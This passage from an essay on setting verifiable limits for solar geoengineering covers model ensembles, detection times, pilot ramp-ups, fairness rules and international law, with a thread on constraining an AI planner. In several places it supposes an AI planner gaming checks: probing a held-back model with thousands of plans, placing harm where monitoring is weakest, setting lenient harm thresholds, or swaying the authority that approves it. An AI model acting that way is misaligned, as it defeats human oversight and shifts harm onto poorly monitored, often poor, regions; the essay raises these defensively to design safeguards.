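### What a handful of models can say about probability

A designer might respond to this spread by writing the limit as a probability, such as "the chance of losing more than 10 DU of ozone must be below 5%", but someone would then have to calculate that chance.

Running one model a hundred times measures only natural variability, because nothing but the simulated weather changes between runs. As Kravitz and colleagues point out, simulations with a single model can only describe that model.

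Using several models is better, but there are too few of them. Imagine, generously, that each model is an independent draw from all the ways the climate might really work, and that a plan breaks the limit in a fraction $p$ of them. The chance that it passes in all of $n$ models is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If an intervention has a 45% chance of failing the test in each of five independent models, it will pass in all five about 5% of the time. Five passes out of five therefore cannot exclude a 45% risk at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a 5% risk would take passes in 59 independent models, and ruling out a 1% risk would take 299. Real models share code and assumptions, so passes in 59 of them would be weaker evidence than passes in 59 independent ones.

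It would be more honest to require that a plan stay within the limit by a stated margin in every available model, without calling the result a probability. The specification should also require a check in at least one model that the planner has no access to. Kravitz's team lists checking a strategy in a different model as one of four basic steps in designing SAI. People would also have to limit how many plans an AI planner can submit for this check, because a planner that could submit thousands and learn which ones pass could exploit the held-back model as it could any other simulator.

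Tests also need to run long enough. Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026) note that SAI's effects on the slowest parts of the climate are hard to judge because simulations are often short compared with the climate's response time and background emissions keep changing. They propose an experiment in which SAI offsets a simple, steady rise in carbon dioxide from a preindustrial start, to make the particles' effects easier to isolate.

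### A limit too small to measure

Once a programme is running, measurements can replace some of the forecasts. The ozone limit is a useful test because it is a single number for a quantity scientists already monitor closely. Waxman and colleagues report that current methods estimate the trend in average ozone at about 1 DU per decade, give or take 1 DU.

Suppose that ozone would have recovered by 1 DU over a programme's first decade, and that the particles destroy exactly 1 DU. Instruments would then show no trend, with an uncertainty of 1 DU. The recovery that would have happened anyway is uncertain by about the same amount. If the two errors are independent, the estimated loss is

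$$1 \pm \sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1 \pm 1.4 \text{ DU}.$$

The true loss could then be anything from more than twice the limit to a small gain. Even this range is optimistic, because a trend from a single decade of data is usually less certain than one from a long record.

The result of any dispute would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If critics must show that the programme has broken the limit, they can do so only when the estimated loss exceeds 2.4 DU. Even a programme that destroys no ozone would fail if the operator had to show that it had kept to the limit. A specification that gives only the number leaves this choice open, so it should also state who bears the burden and what confidence is required.

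Waxman and colleagues say they chose requirements that present or near-future methods can verify, and they leave confidence levels for later work. But they acknowledge that groups of chemistry models cannot resolve a change as small as 1 DU either.

It may be better to limit the particles' total surface area as well as the ozone loss. The particles destroy ozone largely through reactions on their surfaces, and instruments could measure the number and size of the particles much more precisely than a slow change in ozone. Operators could use these measurements to keep the total surface area below a level that is safe in every model. This would not protect against reactions that the models leave out, so operators would still need the direct ozone limit, set at a level that instruments can detect.

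### How long a regional effect stays hidden

Regional changes are harder to detect because local weather varies so much. As a rough guide, suppose that each year's weather is independent, that scientists know the old average exactly, and that they want the change to be twice as large as the uncertainty in the new average. The number of years they need is

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

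where $\delta$ is the size of the change and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from year to year. The ozone rows below treat Waxman's figures for natural variability as standard deviations. The rainfall rows use invented figures.

| Change | Size | Natural variability | Years to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ozone between 60°N and 60°S | 1 DU | 3 DU | 36 |
| Spring ozone at higher latitudes | 3 DU | 20 DU | 178 |
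| Rainfall in one region | 5% | 15% | 36 |
| Rainfall in one region | 10% | 15% | 9 |

Scientists can shorten these times by allowing for known causes of variation, such as volcanic eruptions, but the times are still long compared with a government's term of office or how long farmers will wait during a drought. Waxman and colleagues cite analyses in which natural regional swings exceeded the effect of SAI for years to decades. During that time, a programme that was working as designed could seem to be failing, and one that was drying out a region could seem harmless.

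Checking a limit also requires attribution, which means showing what caused a detected change. This is difficult because there is no second Earth without the programme for comparison. Operators could make attribution easier by raising and lowering the dose on a published schedule, because a change in rainfall that followed the same schedule would be unlikely to have another cause.

If a constraint applies only to harm that people have detected, an AI planner may satisfy it most easily by putting the harm where detection is slowest, in places with very variable rainfall or few weather stations, which are often in poor countries. The constraint should apply to the upper end of the estimated range of harm. Poor monitoring would then count against a plan, and the planner would have a reason to favour better measurements.

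### Starting small

The usual response to this uncertainty is to ramp up gradually. Waxman and colleagues describe two pilot phases. In the first, forcing would stay well below 0.3 watts per square metre, and researchers would measure the particles directly to work out how much sunlight they reflect, to within about 10%. The second would reach roughly 0.3 watts per square metre, about as much as the sun's output varies over its 11-year cycle. At that level, the change in the planet's energy balance should be large enough to measure. The researchers would also like to tag particles so that they could tell from an air sample where and when the particles were released.

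Pilots of this size should be safe to stop. In the one-box model, 0.3 watts per square metre eventually cools the planet by 0.25°C, which is less than the roughly 0.4°C of cooling that people could end abruptly without causing a termination shock.

The pilots would test the equipment well and some of the physics. Stratospheric temperature is the most promising quantity to measure early, because it responds within weeks and the models disagree strongly about it. If heating is proportional to the dose, the most extreme models' predictions would differ by about 0.4 K at a tenth of the full dose in Jörimann's comparison. The instruments requested in Waxman's list could detect local changes of less than 1°C, so they might show which models are wrong.

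But we would learn almost nothing about regional rainfall from the pilots. By the formula above, an effect one-tenth as large takes 100 times as long to detect. A loss of rain that would take 36 years to confirm in a programme of 3 watts per square metre would take 3,600 years in a pilot of 0.3. Brody and colleagues expect uncertainty about the best strategy to shrink during a deployment. They are probably right, but much of what we learned about regional climates would come from doses that could already do harm.

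Each increase in the dose would therefore need evidence from both measurements and models. Measurements of quantities that respond quickly, such as forcing, particle size and stratospheric temperature, should have matched the forecasts made before the previous step. For quantities that are noisy and respond slowly, people would have to rely on models, including any corrected using the early measurements. An AI that adjusts the programme should not be able to approve its own next step, because Quan's controller shows how strongly a simple reward can favour a fast start.

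### Why the ocean is harder to check

Ocean trials have an advantage over SAI because researchers can treat one patch of water and compare it with untreated water nearby, as they did in the LOHAFEX iron experiment. A few weeks of measurements can show a trial's effects close to the site.

The advantage disappears as the water spreads out. A hypothetical pilot that sends a million tonnes of carbon into the deep Southern Ocean would use up about 3.5 million tonnes of oxygen as the carbon decays. Spread through a layer a kilometre deep and covering 20 million square kilometres, this lowers the oxygen content by less than 0.0002 grams per cubic metre, out of roughly 7. No instrument could distinguish that from natural variation. A programme a thousand times larger would remove about 2.5% of the layer's oxygen each year if nothing replaced it, so the effect would become detectable only once it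 was already serious.

Delay is a worse problem than dilution, because ramp-up works only if the effects of one step appear before the next begins. In the earlier example, depleted water took thirty years to reach a fishery. If operators doubled that iron programme every five years as long as they saw no harm, it would be 64 times as large by the time the first depleted water arrived. To avoid this, operators would have to wait thirty years between steps or keep the programme so small that the fishery could survive even if the forecasts were badly wrong.

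## Who decides which side effects are unacceptable

Even if perfect models and measurements showed which regions a cooling programme would help and which it would harm, someone would still have to decide whether one region's loss is acceptable because others gain.

### Counting who would be worse off

In *A Risk-Based Framework for Assessing the Effectiveness of Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering*, Ferraro, Charlton-Perez and Highwood (2014) used a method from medical trials, with stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) as the treatment, to find where it raised the risk of harm. They quadrupled the carbon dioxide in a climate model and then cancelled the warming with a layer of sulphate.

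For each place they counted the years in which temperature or rainfall was more than one standard deviation from its old average. If yearly weather is normally distributed, about 32% of years are that unusual even in an unchanged climate. The risk ratio is

$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{SAI}}}{P_{\text{CO}_2}},$$

where $P_{\text{SAI}}$ and $P_{\text{CO}_2}$ are the shares of unusual years with and without SAI. A ratio above 1 means that SAI made such years more common than warming alone did.

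Stratospheric aerosol injection reduced the risk of unusual temperatures almost everywhere people live. But it increased the risk of unusual rainfall over 42% of the Earth's surface, which holds 36% of the population and produces 60% of economic output. The programme's effect on rainfall would therefore look favourable if regions were weighted by population, but not if they were weighted by economic output.

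The result also depends on the threshold. When the threshold was two standard deviations instead of one, SAI looked harmless over much more of the planet, mainly because unchecked warming seldom changed rainfall that much. Ferraro and colleagues used one simplified model and an extreme amount of carbon dioxide, and they treated increases and decreases in rainfall as equally bad. They warn against using their map as a forecast.

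*Unequal socioeconomic exposure to drought extremes induced by stratospheric aerosol injection* (Fu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used more models and came closer to measuring actual harm by calculating how often each place would be in extreme drought late this century under very high emissions. In the five models that ran the G6sulfur experiment, warming exposed an extra 460 million people a year to extreme drought. SAI reduced that increase by 22.5% worldwide but made it up to 42.9% larger in the least developed countries. The five worst-affected countries were all in central Africa, where the loss of rain outweighed the benefit of cooling, which reduces soil drying.

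Fu and colleagues also examined simulations that used the controller designed by Kravitz's team, which holds three measures of temperature steady. Averaged over the world's land, the controller prevented nearly all the increase in extreme drought. But more people faced extreme drought than under warming alone, because it became more common in densely populated places such as India and eastern China. An AI that minimised the average area in drought would have counted this as a success.

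Most models show a higher risk for the poorest countries, though they disagree strongly. But Bjordal, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Economic Impacts and Emission Responses under Solar Radiation Modification*, found that dimming the sun by 1% would make most countries richer and help low-income countries most. The conflict may come partly from how they modelled the cooling. In Fu's results, simply dimming the sun reduced the poorest countries' economic exposure to drought, while sulphate particles increased it. Ferraro's team likewise found that dimming understates the regional changes in rainfall. Bjordal and colleagues also measured a different outcome, income per person, and a country can lose rain and still gain income if it escapes enough heat.

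### Four rules and four plans

Suppose scientists settled all these disputes and could give each region a single score for how well its people would live. The scores below are invented, and the three regions have equal populations.

| | No cooling | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70 | 75 | 90 | 55 | 85 |
| Coast | 50 | 55 | 80 | 52 | 48 |
| Interior | 30 | 32 | 25 | 50 | 42 |
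| Total | 150 | 162 | 195 | 157 | 175 |

A rule that no region may end up worse off than it would without cooling allows only Plan A. This rule respects people who never agreed to the programme. Its weakness is that it gives every region a veto. It rules out Plan D because the Coast would lose two points, even though the Interior would gain twelve.

Plan B has the greatest total benefit. A planner that maximizes total benefit counts every point equally, whoever receives it, so it accepts a loss in the Interior, which is already the poorest region.

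Giving priority to the worst off leads to Plan C, where the lowest score is 50. This rule protects the people least able to adapt, but it can impose large losses on everyone else. Under Plan C, the North would be 15 points worse off than with no cooling.

A floor of rights sets a minimum that nobody may fall below, such as enough food and water to live on. With a floor of 40, Plans C and D both qualify, and D has the higher total. Doing no cooling fails because it would leave the Interior at 30. A floor can therefore rule out inaction as well as an intervention. The "just" limits that Rockström's team calculated could supply part of such a floor.

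The details of each rule matter almost as much as the choice of rule. If the Interior had three times as many people as each of the other regions, Plan D would have the greatest total instead of Plan B. If today's scores were 75, 60 and 45, and no region were allowed to end up below its current score, every option would fail, including no cooling. A region's average can also be above the floor while some of its people are below it. The Interior's 42 under Plan D might be the average of a city at 64 and farms at 20, so a floor of rights has to apply to people, or at least to groups much smaller than regions.

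Compensation could remove the conflict. If the North and the Coast each gave the Interior 15 points' worth of help under Plan B, the scores would be 75, 65 and 55, and Plan B would win under all four rules. But this assumes that money can make up for lost rain and that the winners pay. The detection times calculated earlier also suggest that a region might wait decades for proof that the programme had caused its loss. A specification that relies on compensation should therefore require the money to be set aside beforehand and paid out when a loss of rain is measured, without requiring proof of its cause.

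### The case for never deploying

The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement initiative would reject all four cooling plans. *Solar Geoengineering* (2022), the article that launched its campaign, argues that today's international political system cannot govern a planetary programme inclusively and justly. By January 2026, more than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed the initiative's open letter, according to its essay *Who opposes solar geoengineering*. The signatories want governments to refuse deployment, outdoor experiments, patents, public money for developing the technology, and support for it in international bodies.

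The initiative's argument about power is strong. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) conclude in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* that only the United States and China could carry out SAI at scale over other countries' objections. A farmer in Burundi has no vote in either country. *Precaution Means Non-Use* argues that consultation would not solve this, because people who are consulted but have no part in the decision have not consented to it.

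The other main argument concerns evidence. *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) describes a November article by an international group led by the law professor Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh. The group argues that precaution normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. For reflecting sunlight, they say, nobody can get that evidence safely, because only a full-scale programme could provide it, and people would already be living with the consequences. The earlier calculation that a small pilot might take thousands of years to reveal a regional loss of rain supports this argument.

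They also expect the prospect of cooling to make it easier to keep emitting. Bjordal's simulations offer some support, because emissions were higher with the dimming than without it.

### The case for comparing risks

Other researchers reply that refusing to cool the planet also harms people. Harding et al. (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, note that warming will increase temperature-related deaths most in the hottest and poorest regions. They want decision-makers to weigh the climate risks an intervention reduces against the risks it adds. On this view, a limit that considers only the harm from particles could prevent a few deaths from the intervention but allow many more from heat.

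Precaution can also support geoengineering research. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle and the Search for Climate Safety* (2025) points out that scientists originally proposed geoengineering as a precaution they hoped nobody would ever use. Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) argue that rejecting public research in advance would deprive future governments of knowledge they might need. A government facing a climate emergency in 2050 could then have to choose between an untested programme and no programme at all.

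The UN Environment Programme's working paper *Solar Radiation Modification* (May 2026) concludes that reflecting sunlight is not currently a viable response to climate change, and notes that idealised models assume coordinated government and stable deployment. Comparing a perfectly run sunlight-reflection programme with a realistic failure to cut emissions favours the programme. A specification should require the planner to use the same political assumptions for both, and to include programmes that stop suddenly or that one country controls.

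### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides disagree less about the facts than they appear to. Both want emissions to fall, and the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review that weighs risks against benefits, also states that these methods only mask warming.

If every climate model showed that SAI would harm no region, most people who compare risks would be largely satisfied, but supporters of non-use would still object that a few governments controlled the temperature and that later generations could not safely stop SAI. Better rainfall forecasts therefore cannot settle the dispute. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments could ever run such a programme fairly, and about who should have to prove what before one begins. They may also disagree about whether causing harm deliberately is worse than failing to prevent equal harm.

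Non-use is politically difficult too, because an agreement would mean little without the two countries most able to break it. But countries could probably agree on zero use more easily than on a target temperature, and compliance would probably be easier to check. In *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, Dreiman and Green (2025) take a middle position. They ask whether stratospheric aerosol injection could escape human control, have unforeseen effects or be misused, and answer yes to all three, but treat the answers as a guide to better governance. They find many practical proposals for improving control and knowledge, but far fewer for making sure that people use the technology well.

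An AI would need different instructions for non-use than for comparing risks. Non-use would prohibit stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) however well it scored, while comparing risks would leave it permitted and weigh its harms against its benefits. An AI should not choose between these positions, and a designer who gives it a score to maximise has already chosen to compare risks.

### What the law already says

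*Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (Hassan, 2024) reports that decision X/33, which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in 2010, discourages large-scale geoengineering. The decision invites governments to allow no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis and they have properly considered the risks, with an exception for small research studies in controlled settings. Campaigners call this a moratorium, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because an invitation is not binding and the United States has never joined the convention.

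The parties reaffirmed the decision in 2024. According to the campaign organisation ETC Group (2024), they did so partly in a text on coral bleaching, which is relevant because researchers want to use marine cloud brightening to protect reefs. The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026, and Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they agreed all the major texts. Anyone encoding the 2010 decision should first check it against those texts.

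The ENMOD convention of 1977 bans hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Its negotiators recorded that "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season. These definitions are the closest thing in this area of law to limits that a computer could check, and any large SAI programme would exceed both. But ENMOD permits peaceful uses and forbids damage only as a means of attacking another country, so it does not cover damage that is a side effect. The London Protocol's amendment on marine geoengineering uses almost the same phrase, but ENMOD's negotiators meant their definitions only for their own treaty.

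The duty to prevent significant harm to other countries' environments is broader. It belongs to customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. Three international courts have recently given advisory opinions on states' duties over climate change, and *Precaution Means Non-Use* summarises them as follows:

| Court | Date | What the initiative takes from the opinion |
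|---|---|---|
| International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | 2024 | States fail in their duty to protect the sea if they disregard risks of serious harm |
| International Court of Justice | July 2025 | The duty to prevent significant environmental harm binds every state, and precaution guides how they apply it |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 2025 | The burden of proof can shift in environmental cases, and no state may opt out of the ban on massive, irreversible environmental harm |

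The initiative concludes that anyone who wants to deploy SAI must first prove it safe. That is an advocate's reading and goes further than the opinions, which are not binding and did not decide whether a country may cool the planet. The same duty also covers harm from greenhouse gases, so people who compare risks can appeal to it as well. The initiative replies that the danger of warming is a reason to cut emissions.

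Political statements have mostly moved towards restriction. African states have called for non-use three times since 2023, according to *From moratorium to mandate* by the think tank CFG, and Mexico has announced a ban on experiments. The EU has called for full use of the precautionary principle and for talks on international governance. CFG supports a moratorium on deployment but not on research. UNEP's working paper also favours more research, which prompted the initiative's reply.

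### Whether a machine could follow the law

An AI system could not use most of this law as a limit on outcomes. "Significant harm" has no numerical definition, and how much care is enough depends on what a country knew and could have done. An AI system told to obey the duty to prevent harm would have to set its own threshold, and if it were also trying to cool the planet, it would have a reason to set a lenient one.

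The law works better as a rule about permission. A simple program can check the constraint "Release nothing unless this named authority has approved this plan." The constraint needs no definition of significant harm, because people make that judgement before they approve the plan. But naming the authority is difficult. No body now has the power to approve SAI on behalf of the world, so an AI that needed global permission could not use SAI until governments created one.

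A single government could name itself as the authority, and the constraint would protect nobody outside its borders. Requiring permission also gives an AI a reason to influence whoever grants that permission. The AI should therefore contact the authority only through reports in a fixed format, and the authority should have independent scientists check those reports.

### Choices to leave to people

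People have to decide whether to allow an intervention, how much cooling to aim for, and which decision rule to use. They must also choose the unit of account, since the same plan can look good when a planner counts people and bad when it counts income. They have to set the minimum rights that every plan must respect and decide which losses money can compensate for. They should make all these choices before they see how the plans rank, or each government will be tempted to support whichever rule selects its favourite plan.

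An AI can still help by ranking the plans under every rule that a government has seriously proposed. If one plan comes near the top of all the rankings, the choice of rule matters less. If each rule selects a different plan, as in the invented example, the AI should show the decision-makers all of those results instead of recommending a single plan.

### Changing the limits while a programme runs

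Any limits set at the start will need revision, because scientists will learn more and people may change their minds about what they will accept. But a power to revise can also make limits meaningless, for example if a programme exceeds its limit on ozone loss and its managers respond by raising the limit.

One safeguard is to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, any five affected countries could tighten a limit temporarily, while loosening it would require a year's notice and the consent of nearly all affected countries. The AI could calculate the effects of a proposed change, but it could not propose changes or apply them before people had signed them. Every version of the specification should stay on record, with the reason for each change.

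How often an effect is reviewed should also depend on how long it takes to appear. Stratospheric temperature could reasonably be reviewed every year, but yearly reviews of regional rainfall would mostly reflect chance variation. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) addresses this timing problem, which differs between strategies as well as between variables.

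If a new limit is set below a large programme's current dose, the programme should begin its planned phase-down rather than cut the dose suddenly, unless continuing would do more harm than termination shock.

Countries have less power to refuse consent once a programme is under way. Before it starts, every affected country could have a veto that would prevent it from being built. Once the programme is masking a full degree of warming, a country that withdraws its consent can ask only for a phase-down, which would take about 50 years at the pace Parker and Irvine suggest. Most of the people living through the phase-down would have had no part in the original decision.
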